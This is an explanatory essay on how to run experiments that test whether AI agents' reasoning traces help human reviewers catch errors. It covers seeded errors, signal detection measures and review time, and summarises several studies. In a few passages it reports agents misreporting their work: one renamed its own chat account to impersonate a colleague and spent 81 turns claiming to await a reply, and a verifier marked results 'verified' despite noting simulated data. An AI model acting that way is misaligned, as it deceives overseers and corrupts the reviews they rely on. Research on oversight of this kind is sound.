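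Because the effects run in opposite directions, they can cancel out. Suppose traces raise the hit rate by 30 points for errors they reveal and lower it by 15 points for errors they explain away. If one third of the seeded errors are of the revealed kind and two thirds are explained away, the average effect is

⅓ × 30 − ⅔ × 15 = 10 − 10 = 0.

In 300 reviews of faulty runs, reviewers with the trace would catch 30 more of the 100 errors it reveals and 30 fewer of the 200 it explains away. An experimenter who looked only at the total would conclude that traces make no difference. If the proportions were reversed, the average detection rate would rise by 15 percentage points (20 − 5). Because the average depends on the mix of errors planted, experimenters should report results for each kind separately.

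The invented company plants two errors of each kind among its eight faulty runs, so every reviewer judges one error of each kind with the trace and one without it. If the company knows the mix of errors its own agent makes, it can then weight the results by that mix.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of what the mix might be in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They analysed 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering questions. In 68 of them, evidence against the error appeared before the run ended. In 41 of those, the evidence reached an agent that never mentioned it, so it would appear only in the log. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on regardless. One verifier, for example, noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs.

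If those proportions held elsewhere, traces would not mention the largest group of errors. But the researchers had Claude, Anthropic's model, label the runs, and no human checked these particular labels. They also didn't sort the evidence by what a reviewer would see, so the match with the table is loose.

### How natural errors differ

Natural errors tend to start early. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the typical error occurred 18% of the way through, and about two thirds of the run then passed before the failure became visible. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in coding agents' failed runs, where a model drafted the labels and two people settled every one. Those runs had a median length of 27 steps. Half had gone wrong by step 7, and the first visible sign came at around step 16. An error just before the final payment is easier for experimenters to plant, but reviewers of a long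 run would more often face an early mistake followed by a lot of sensible-looking work.

Natural failures can also involve more than one error. Wang and colleagues found a second, independent error that contributed to the failure in 34 of their 95 runs. A reviewer could reject such a run after noticing either error, whereas a seeded run contains only one. Seeding a single error is still worth the loss of realism, because experimenters cannot tell which error a reviewer noticed when there are two.

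Experimenters would be unlikely to invent some natural errors. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

The kinds of error seeded matter too. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the most common cause of failure was a false premise, where the agent acted on something it hadn't checked (30.7%), followed by gaps in its knowledge (24.0%) and neglect of a stated requirement (14.9%). The invoice agent's surcharge is a false premise, so it is a reasonable error to seed. A test of only arithmetic slips would be less informative, as would one without silent defects, which produce no error message.

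An experiment can overstate how well reviewers detect errors if it seeds the wrong mix of error types. *Critical or Compliant?* reports that omissions were the most common error in real reasoning from six models, though GPT-5.2, one of the six, labelled the errors. Its participants caught an average of 58% of errors, with the three types weighted equally. If omissions made up two thirds of the errors and the other two types split the rest, the same detection rates would give an average of 49%.

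Experimenters can check how much all this matters by including some natural failures. Automatic tests like those Zhao and colleagues used are a good source, because they can catch failures that nobody reading the run would have noticed. The exact location of a natural error is harder to establish. Human labellers had marked a decisive step in 88 runs, and Wang and colleagues' starting point fell within one step of it in only 52. But experimenters can score reviewers' verdicts knowing only whether each run succeeded. If traces have about the same effect on verdicts for natural and seeded errors, the seeded results become more credible.

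### Rare errors

Half the runs in the company's test are faulty. Faults would be rarer in real use, because a company would soon stop using an agent that failed that often, and people are worse at finding things that are rarely there. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), using searches like those in baggage screening. When they cut the share of searches with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to a later paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

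Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers during screening than six radiologists did when they later reviewed all 100 cases together. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives the normal rate as three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened.

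Reading an audit trail differs from searching an image. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some misses happen because people habitually press "absent" and respond too fast. A reviewer who spends several minutes on each run is less likely to make that mistake. However, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention, which could easily also affect a reviewer after forty correct invoices in a row.

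When errors are rare, the trace may affect reviewers differently, and the share of errors they catch could also change. A bored reviewer may accept a plausible surcharge that an alert one would have checked, or may notice a problem only because the agent mentions it. A test in which half the runs are faulty can't show which of these happens when errors are rare.

Seeding can also train reviewers. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. Students found more of these rare Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and gave feedback on them. In a second experiment with two possible targets, the benefit was greater for the target that appeared more often in the extra displays. A further experiment suggested that the improvement came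 from targets seeming more common, so it would persist without feedback. By analogy, reviewers who keep seeing false surcharges may get better at spotting those but not duplicate payments, which is another reason to vary the errors.

A realistic error rate requires many more reviews. To get 200 reviews of faulty runs in each condition, the company needs 400 reviews per condition if half the runs are faulty and 20,000 if 1% are. If each reviewer judges eight runs per condition, that means 50 reviewers in the first case and 2,500 in the second.

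As a compromise, the company could vary the error rate, giving most reviewers eight faulty runs out of 16 and a separate group only two, one in each condition. A hundred people in the second group would provide 100 reviews of faulty runs per condition. Sixteen runs may be too few for reviewers to learn that errors are rare (Becker and colleagues gave their students 50 practice displays), so the company should tell both groups the actual rate. If the trace has a similar effect in both groups, the result is less likely to depend on the high error rate. If the effect shrinks or reverses when errors are rarer, the company shouldn't apply the result from the 50% group to its daily work.

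Even the second group has an error rate of 12.5%, so a conclusion about a 1% rate would still be an extrapolation. A company that already reviews payments every day could instead copy Evans and colleagues and slip a few seeded runs into the normal queue over several months, choosing at random whether each comes with its trace. It would have to make sure no seeded payment reached a bank.

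## Measuring whether reviewers find more errors

To tell whether traces help reviewers find errors, experimenters have to measure both the hit rate (H), which is the share of faulty runs that reviewers flag, and the false-alarm rate (F), which is the share of correct runs that they flag. The hit rate isn't enough on its own, because a reviewer who flagged every run would catch every seeded error.

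Suppose the invented company's reviewers produce these results:

| | Log only | Log and trace |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 40% | 55% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 65% | 67.5% |

With the trace, reviewers catch more errors but raise twice as many false alarms. The trace may help them tell faulty runs from correct ones, or it may only make them more willing to flag any run. Signal detection theory can separate these explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to catch inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

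### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that each run leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Faulty runs arouse more suspicion on average, but a correct run can look more suspicious than a faulty one. The reviewer flags a run when their suspicion exceeds a threshold called the criterion.

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives formulas for sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between reviewers' average suspicion of faulty runs and of correct ones, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that reviewers can't tell the two apart. The criterion, c, is 0 when reviewers have no bias either way, positive when they are reluctant to flag runs and negative when they flag them readily.

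d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard normal curve, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so z(0.50) = 0. Similarly, z(0.10) = −1.28 and z(0.90) = 1.28.

For the log-only reviews:

d′ = z(0.40) − z(0.10) = −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03

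c = −½(−0.25 − 1.28) = 0.77

For the reviews with traces:

d′ = z(0.55) − z(0.20) = 0.13 + 0.84 = 0.97

c = −½(0.13 − 0.84) = 0.36

Sensitivity hardly changed, while the criterion fell by more than half. Reviewers with the trace flagged more runs but were no better at telling faulty runs from correct ones. With a d′ of 1.03, reviewers with only the log would have caught about 57% of the faulty runs if they had flagged 20% of the correct ones, as reviewers with the trace did. That is slightly more than reviewers with the trace caught. The company could perhaps get the same result by telling reviewers to flag anything doubtful.

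The share of correct verdicts doesn't show this. It rises from 65% with the log alone to 67.5% with the trace because the log-only reviewers were too reluctant to flag runs in a test where half were faulty. If only 1% were faulty, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give 89.5% correct verdicts with the log and about 80% with the trace.

A lower criterion for flagging errors may still be worthwhile if a wrong payment costs thousands of euros and a second look takes two minutes. Among 1,000 payments of which 10 are faulty, reviewers with traces would catch 1.5 more errors on average and delay 99 more correct payments, or 66 extra false alarms for each extra error caught.

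Knowing whether sensitivity or criterion changed also helps in choosing a remedy. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in criterion. In those cases, a remedy meant to help inspectors tell faulty items from good ones would not address the cause.

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), training on telling real images from AI-generated ones raised participants' sensitivity (d′) by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while their criterion (c), which measures bias toward one answer, fell by only 0.12 (p = 0.23). The training used 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones. That imbalance could have simply taught participants to answer "AI" more often, but this would have lowered c rather than raised d′.

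*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tests a task closer to agent review. Its 86 participants each judged ten assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. GPT models had written the assertions, and half were wrong. Participants accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, which is a hit rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 26%. They therefore discriminated poorly between correct and incorrect assertions (d′ of about 0.62) and leaned towards accepting assertions (c of about 0.33).

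Some assertions came with a plain-English comment and others did not. The comments did not improve accuracy overall. The experiment directly compares showing an explanation with hiding it, but the researchers deliberately made three of the four kinds of comment inaccurate, and poor comments led to worse judgments than exact ones. The comments also described what an assertion meant, whereas a reasoning trace sets out steps towards an action. Unchanged accuracy could also hide a change in criterion, if comments made programmers more willing to accept assertions whether or not they were correct.

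### Few runs per reviewer

Each of the company's reviewers judges only four faulty and four correct runs per condition, so individual d′ values are unreliable. At a true false-alarm rate of 10%, about two thirds of reviewers would flag none of their four correct runs. Their measured false-alarm rate would be 0, and z(0) is minus infinity.

A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of runs before calculating each rate, so 0 out of 4 becomes 0.5 out of 5, or 10%. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values* (Hautus, 1995) tested this correction on simulated experiments with 20 to 400 trials. It was less biased than the main alternative, which adjusts only rates of 0 and 1, but it always underestimated d′, by an amount that depended on the criterion.

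That dependence is a serious problem if traces change the criterion. If every reviewer had exactly the hit and false-alarm rates in the company's results, the average corrected d′ from four faulty and four correct runs would be about 0.76 with the log and 0.84 with the trace. The true values are 1.03 with the log and 0.97 with the trace, so the correction would make the trace look better when it is slightly worse.

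The company can avoid most of this by adding up all reviewers' flags before calculating the rates. Stanislaw and Todorov caution that pooling suits only people with similar sensitivity and criteria. For example, if half the reviewers have a c of 0.5, half have a c of −0.5, and all have a d′ of 1, the pooled rates give a d′ of 0.88. A statistical model fitted to all the reviews at once can allow for such differences.

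The formula for d′ also assumes that reviewers' suspicion varies as much among faulty runs as among correct ones. Testing this assumption requires graded answers rather than simple verdicts. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people judged whether two faces belonged to the same person on a scale from −3 (certainly different) to 3 (certainly the same). The researchers treated each of the six cut-offs on the scale as a separate criterion and calculated d′ and c at each.

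The company can build a similar scale from the verdict and the confidence rating, running from "faulty, very sure" to "correct, very sure". Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off produces a curve, and the area under it measures sensitivity without the equal-variation assumption. The area is also easier to explain than d′, because it is how often reviewers would pick out the faulty run if they saw it beside a correct one. If the assumption holds, the company's d′ values correspond to areas of 77% with the log and 75% with the trace.

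### Verdict, location and reason

A reviewer can flag a faulty run for the wrong reason, and d′ still counts that as a hit. How much this matters depends on how reviewers reach their verdicts. Suppose that suspicion is not a matter of degree, and that a reviewer either finds the error or flags the run as often as if it were correct. If f is the share who really find the error, then

H = f + (1 − f)F, so f = (H − F) / (1 − F).

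The company's figures give 33% with the log and 44% with the trace. On this account, traces help reviewers find errors, even though d′ doesn't improve. One hit rate and one false-alarm rate per condition aren't enough to tell which account is right, so the experimenters should also ask reviewers what they found.

After each verdict, the company's software prompts the reviewer to click on the step where the payment went wrong and explain the problem in a sentence. The table shows how the software might score answers for the run with the false surcharge.

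| Verdict | Step chosen | Stated reason | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 2, purchase order | "The contract doesn't allow a surcharge" | Hit and find |
| Faulty | 4, payment | "Paid €380 more than we ordered" | Hit and find |
| Faulty | 3, bank account | "I don't recognise this account" | Hit only |
| Faulty | 4, payment | "Something feels off" | Hit only |
| Correct | None | None | Miss |

Scorers should accept the second answer because reviewers with only the log never see the word "surcharge". If scorers required the first answer, only reviewers with the trace would see the wording needed for full marks. Researchers should therefore list the acceptable steps and reasons before the reviews begin, including those that a careful reader of either display could write.

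In a short log, picking the right step is weak evidence on its own that a reviewer found the error. If two of the four steps count as correct, a reviewer who clicks at random is right half the time. Comparing the steps reviewers pick can still reveal differences that don't show up in their verdicts, as it did between two of the formats that Lim and colleagues tested.

Asking the extra questions only after a reviewer marks a run as faulty can discourage flagging, because reviewers soon learn that "correct" is less work. The company therefore asks everyone who marks a run as correct to name the step they checked most carefully and say what they found.

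Two people should score the reasons without knowing which display the reviewer had. Some reviewers will quote the trace, which reveals which display they had, so a third person may need to paraphrase those answers first. The company reports the share of real finds alongside d′ rather than in its formula, because a correct run has no error to locate and so gives no corresponding rate.

### An earlier search for an agent's faults

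In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) scored the location and description of faults separately. They adapted the After-Action Review, a debriefing method devised by the US Army, for people who assess AI agents. The 65 participants had played strategy games but had never taken a course in AI. They watched an agent lose a specially made StarCraft II game, then searched for faults in a diagram of its reasoning. The diagram showed moves the agent had considered, the situations it predicted and its estimated chances of winning.

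It also contained ten bugs. In one, the agent predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which the rules of the game don't allow. All ten came from errors the agent really made, but the researchers exaggerated nine of them because people in pilot sessions rarely noticed the subtle ones.

A coin toss assigned 33 people to use the review method, which required them to finish one row of the diagram before starting another. For each problem, they described what had happened, why, and what they would change, and they could give it a label. The other 32 marked and described problems in any order they liked.

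Participants earned up to one point for marking a bug's location and up to one for describing it, with half a point for a partial description. Those who used the review method earned 23.3% of the available points, compared with 8.0% for the others. They also reported more problems, 13.2 on average against 6.3. Their precision, measured as points earned relative to the number of reports, was higher too (17.9% vs. 11.6%, p = 0.046), which suggests that they did not find more bugs only by reporting more.

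The researchers conclude that people with the review method were almost six times as likely to find a given bug. That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of probabilities. The share of points they earned was about three times as high.

Every diagram contained bugs, so the experiment can't provide a false-alarm rate or a d′. Both groups saw the same diagram, so the experiment compares ways of working through an agent's reasoning and doesn't test whether seeing the reasoning helps. The review group also took longer, which may explain part of its success. Its members still missed most of the bugs, even though they could see the agent's reasoning and had at least ten minutes for each of the two moves they examined.

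### Undecided reviewers and unplanned errors

Some reviewers will want to answer "cannot tell", and the rule for counting that answer can change the result. If 100 reviews of faulty runs produce 40 flags, 40 passes and 20 answers of "cannot tell", the hit rate is 40% if "cannot tell" counts as a pass, 60% if it counts as a flag, and 50% if the experimenters exclude those answers.

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) asked people to judge whether their online teammates were humans or AI systems. It left "Not sure" answers out of d′ and reported them separately. Doing this is riskier in a test of traces, because if reviewers are undecided less often with a trace, the answers that remain with and without it no longer cover the same mix of easy and hard runs.

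The rule for scoring "cannot tell" answers should follow what an undecided reviewer would do at work. If the reviewer would hold the payment, "cannot tell" should count as flagging an error, on correct runs as well as faulty ones. The invented company avoids the problem by making reviewers choose "correct" or "faulty" and letting them express doubt through the confidence rating.

Reviewers may also find real errors that nobody planted. For example, someone might correctly object to a supposedly correct run because the invoice is addressed to a different company. Khanna and colleagues gave credit only for their ten known bugs, so reporting any other problem lowered a participant's precision. This scoring method is simple, but it penalises people for finding real errors that the experimenters missed.

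It is fairer to have two checkers examine each new objection without knowing which display the reviewer saw. If the payment is wrong, the experimenters should reclassify the run as incorrect or drop it, for every reviewer in both conditions. Crediting only the reviewer who raised the objection would favour whichever condition produces more flags, since more flags will catch more errors by chance.

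If a reviewer flags an unplanned error in a run that already has a seeded one, the flag is still a hit because the payment was wrong anyway. It doesn't count as finding the seeded error, so the company records it separately.

### Checks that cannot expose the error

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers can work hard and still miss an error. In the experiment, 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks for which a coding agent wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible failure: it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect and passed the check. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

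The experiment shows how often people catch an error planted in an agent's work and where their checking fails. It can't show whether reasoning traces help, because the researchers did not vary how much of the agent's reasoning people saw.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). The rate varied by task, from 1 of 12 for code that merged overlapping class times to 9 of 12 for code that totalled customers' bills. It also rose with self-rated programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

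Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each task. Each round of the session included one silent defect per person. The table shows how many tasks reached each stage in the first and second rounds.

| Stage | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 | 40 |
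| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Resolved it | 9 | 17 | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects without going through all these stages, which brings the total to 28.

People most often missed the defect because they checked something that could not have exposed it. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. A participant had to read the relevant line, or try a charge with an equal refund and notice that the balance was not zero. In 23 of the 71 tasks, people did only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, they produced a result that showed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

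Resolving a defect is a stricter standard than flagging it. Adding the two defects resolved by other routes to the 30 in the table gives 32 out of 71 recognised, or 45%. This is closer to what a hit rate would mean for an invoice reviewer. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the tasks with correct code, so these results don't provide a d′ either.

Confidence was little help in identifying the failures. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they missed the defect. Time was more informative, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But the longer time includes fixing the code, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have revealed the missed defects.

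The researchers also recorded eye movements, heart rate and typing. People who resolved a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish the two groups. None of these measures can replace testing reviewers on runs with known answers.

The resolution rate rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second (p = 0.009 after allowing for differences between tasks). Participants did extra checks about as often as before, but more of the checks were relevant and participants interpreted the results better. Between rounds, participants learned how their first three solutions had done. One said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Every participant got this feedback, so the experiment can't separate its effect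 from that of practice.

A visible failure may also have made participants more alert for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one task with correct code came in between. An exact test gave p = 0.046, but the second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the finding suggestive. Overall, participants caught about the same share of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure (39%) as afterwards (40%).

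If the pattern is real, an obvious error in one invoice could help reviewers catch a subtle one in the next, whether or not they have a trace. The company therefore shuffles the runs within each condition separately for each reviewer, and doesn't tell reviewers their results until the session ends.

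## Measuring review time

Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent longer on the tasks where they resolved a defect, so a quick review is not necessarily a good one. The invented company still needs to know how much review time a trace adds or saves. It has to time reviews the same way with and without the trace, then consider the times together with the errors reviewers missed.

### Starting and stopping the clock

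The company's software times each review from when the whole run appears on the screen to when the reviewer submits a verdict. Starting when the reviewer requests the run would include loading time, which may be longer for a page with a long trace. After submitting the verdict, reviewers rate their confidence and describe what they found, and the software times those answers separately.

Measured review time can depend heavily on when timing stops. In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues stopped timing at the verdict, but in an earlier one they also counted the time people spent thinking aloud and writing out their reasons. The average review took nearly four minutes in the last study and about seven in the earlier one, and the extra activities counted probably explain part of that gap.

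Review time also depends on what the reviewer has already seen. Lim and colleagues timed every item, but each participant read six versions of a solution to the same problem, so participants would probably read the later ones faster whatever their format. The company's reviewers see each payment only once.

Answering the phone during a review can add ten minutes to the recorded time. The software can log when a reviewer last scrolled, clicked or typed, but people also sit still when they read. Removing every pause longer than 30 seconds would delete reading time, and probably more in the condition with more to read. The company subtracts only pauses longer than five minutes, sets this rule before the test, and reports the results with and without the subtraction.

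A time limit cuts slow reviews short, so their full length isn't measured. If every review takes 8 minutes with the log and 12 with the trace, a 10-minute limit reduces the measured difference from 4 minutes to 2. A limit can also change verdicts, because people hurry or don't finish. If the software counts an unfinished review as an approval, as in the court study below, it records a missed error when the run is faulty and a correct verdict when the run is good. The company would do better to set no limit, or to choose one that hardly anyone reached in the pilot and report how many reviews reached it.

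### Typical reviews and total hours

A few reviews usually take much longer than the rest, so the choice of average matters. Suppose four reviews in each condition take these times:

| | Minutes | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 3, 4, 5, 8 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Log and trace | 2, 3, 4, 15 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

The geometric mean is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the times and converting the result back to minutes, which gives long reviews less weight. By that measure, reviews with the trace are 7% faster. By the ordinary mean, they are 20% slower, a ratio of 6 to 5. Both figures are correct because the geometric mean describes a typical review, while the ordinary mean reflects the total hours.

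In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) found that the averaging method changed the estimated slowdown in METR's 2025 study, in which experienced software developers completed 246 tasks with or without AI tools. AI made the developers 19% slower by the geometric mean and 24% slower by the ratio of means. The two figures differ mostly because the times with AI were more spread out.

The company pays for hours, so the main result should be the ratio of mean review times with and without traces. Log times are also worth reporting, because one very long review affects them less. The experimenters should choose the main measure before they see the data, so that they can't pick the one that favours traces.

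We can't tell from either average how many reviews the trace made faster. A reviewer can review a run for the first time only once, with or without the trace, so experimenters never see both times for the same reviewer and run. Lijo calculates from METR's data that the share of tasks AI sped up could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

### Reading time and checking time

The easiest way to review faster is to check less. Lijo imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft with two wrong figures. One checks it against the sources, corrects both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, is satisfied and finishes in six minutes. Measured by time alone, the second analyst did better, despite missing both errors.

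A simple model shows how checking time and missed errors are related. Lijo takes it from the search theory that Koopman developed for the US Navy in 1946. If a run contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes of checking is

s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ),

where κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The model assumes that a reviewer who hasn't yet found the error is as likely to find it in the next minute as in any other. With κ = 5, five minutes of checking finds 1 − exp(−1), or 63%, of errors. Another five minutes finds 63% of those that remain, for a total of 86%.

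If reviewers spend five minutes on each run and reading the trace takes two minutes, they have three minutes left to check the payment.

| | Minutes of checking | κ | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 5 | 5 | 63% |
| Trace that doesn't make errors easier to find | 3 | 5 | 45% |
| Trace that makes them somewhat easier to find | 3 | 4 | 53% |
| Trace that makes them much easier to find | 3 | 3 | 63% |

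The trace has to cut κ from 5 to 3 to match the log. At κ = 4, checking is more efficient, but reviewers still find fewer errors than with the log because reading the trace leaves them too little time to check. With ten minutes per run, they would have eight minutes left to check, and a κ of 4 would be enough to match the log.

Reviewers given the κ = 4 trace might still stop after five minutes, in which case their hit rate falls by 10 points. Or they might keep checking until they have found 63% of the errors, the same share as before, which takes six minutes per review. An experiment that measured only time would miss the lower hit rate in the first case, and one that measured only errors would miss the extra minute in the second.

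The model is a simplification. Reviewers may notice an error while reading the trace, so those two minutes can be part of the search. Dissanayake and colleagues found that some reviewers never make the check that would expose the error. Spending more time on the same checks would not help them. The model also leaves out false alarms.

### Putting a price on missed errors

When traces make reviews faster but less accurate, the company has to decide whether the time saved is worth the extra errors. Lijo's "break-even defect cost" helps with that decision:

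break-even cost = minutes saved per run ÷ extra errors missed per run.

In his example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks. The break-even repair time is 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes, so the tool saves time overall only if a missed error takes less than ten hours to fix. He also applies the formula to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which some consultants used GPT-4 on a task it handled badly. One group with GPT-4 finished 11.5 minutes sooner than the group without it, but was wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. That gives a break-even repair time of about 47 minutes, little more than the 38 minutes the task took without GPT-4.

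The same division works when traces slow reviews but help reviewers catch more errors. In the company's earlier results, traces helped reviewers catch 1.5 more of the 10 errors in 1,000 payments. If traces also add three minutes to each review, reviewers spend 3,000 more minutes in total, or 2,000 for each extra error caught. The trace is worth showing only if catching an error is worth more than about 33 hours of work. The 99 extra false alarms, at two minutes each, add about 130 minutes per extra error caught.

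Half the payments in the test are faulty, so the same 3,000 minutes would catch 75 more errors, or one per 40 minutes. This makes the trace look 50 times more worthwhile. The company should therefore calculate the break-even cost using the error rate it expects in daily work.

### Deciding how much to check

Lijo also works out how long a reviewer should check if the aim is to minimise total time, including the cost of missed errors. Let q be the share of runs that the reviewer believes are faulty, c the cost in minutes of missing an error, and R the time it takes to repair one. The best checking time is

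V = κ ln(q/q₀), where q₀ = κ/(c − R).

If q is below q₀, checking isn't worth the time. With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, q₀ is about 0.85%. A reviewer who correctly believes that 10% of runs are faulty should check each one for 12.3 minutes, and would then miss an error in 0.85% of runs. Suppose persuasive traces convince the reviewer that only 1% are faulty, when 10% still are. The formula then gives 50 seconds of checking, which would look like a saving of more than 11 minutes per review, but the reviewer would miss errors in 8.5% of runs.

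Lijo tested part of this theory on AI reviewers. A Claude model checked short financial briefs written by a smaller Claude model. Each brief had nine figures from company filings. Lijo told the reviewer that looking up a figure would take 3 minutes and that a missed error would waste 10 hours. In one set of 40 briefs, 30% contained an error. The reviewer let no errors through when it was given that rate. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked up no figures in 29 of the 40 reviews and let errors through in nine briefs (22.5%).

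The experiment supports the claim that misplaced trust makes reviews faster and worse, at least for this model. But the reviewer almost always checked everything or nothing, whereas the formula predicts a gradual change. Its instructions also told it what costs to use, so the results are not direct evidence about people.

Some evidence suggests that people also consider how much effort checking takes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 participants in total. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, half the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, while the rest also saw a path to it drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

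Seeing a path through the maze made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits. This makes sense if people were weighing effort, because solving a small maze takes little more work than checking a path through it. In later experiments, explanations that were easier to check led to a larger drop in how often people accepted wrong answers. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid more for correct ones.

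The invoice test could therefore miss a benefit if its logs are short enough for reviewers to check easily without help. It could also underestimate how carefully people check at work if it pays a flat fee, which rewards finishing early. But a path drawn on a maze is unusually easy to check, since a reader only has to follow the line until it hits a wall. Most reasoning traces are probably more like the written directions ("left, up, right") that Vasconcelos and colleagues used as an explanation that was harder to check. The maze experiment also compared an explanation with the answer alone, so participants had no action log in either condition.

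### Redesigning the trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to make traces quicker to review. They ran three studies at a large technology firm, each with 12 employees who had some experience with agents. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

In the first study, participants gave Magentic-UI three tasks to do at once and then checked its work. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 searches for tuna recipes and 10 of 12 calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them worked out the right answer. Nine of the 12 participants complained that the agent's text, screenshots or plans were too long, repetitive or hard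 to relate to meaningful steps.

The second study tried three shorter displays, with the full trace still available beside each. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with ticks beside the requirements it had met. Each display came with two wrong answers and one right answer to judge.

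| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers | Average time on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 294 seconds | 574 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 542 seconds | 492 seconds |

People did best with the specification but took longest with it overall. That fits the search model, in which more checking finds more errors. However, people did better with the citation display than with the flowchart, and took less time. Each display was tested with different questions, so some displays may have had easier ones. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgment. They decided on this rule after running the study but before analysing the results.

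For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this redesigned trace and four with the standard one. Half the answers in each set were wrong, and the researchers balanced the order of conditions and tasks across participants. Participants could use the web freely, and a timer turned red after five minutes.

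| | Standard trace | Redesigned trace | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |

The effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between the conditions in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. All three intervals are very wide and include zero. Converted to seconds, the interval for time runs from roughly 80 seconds faster to 50 seconds slower. Accuracy differed by two reviews, 37 correct out of 48 compared with 35.

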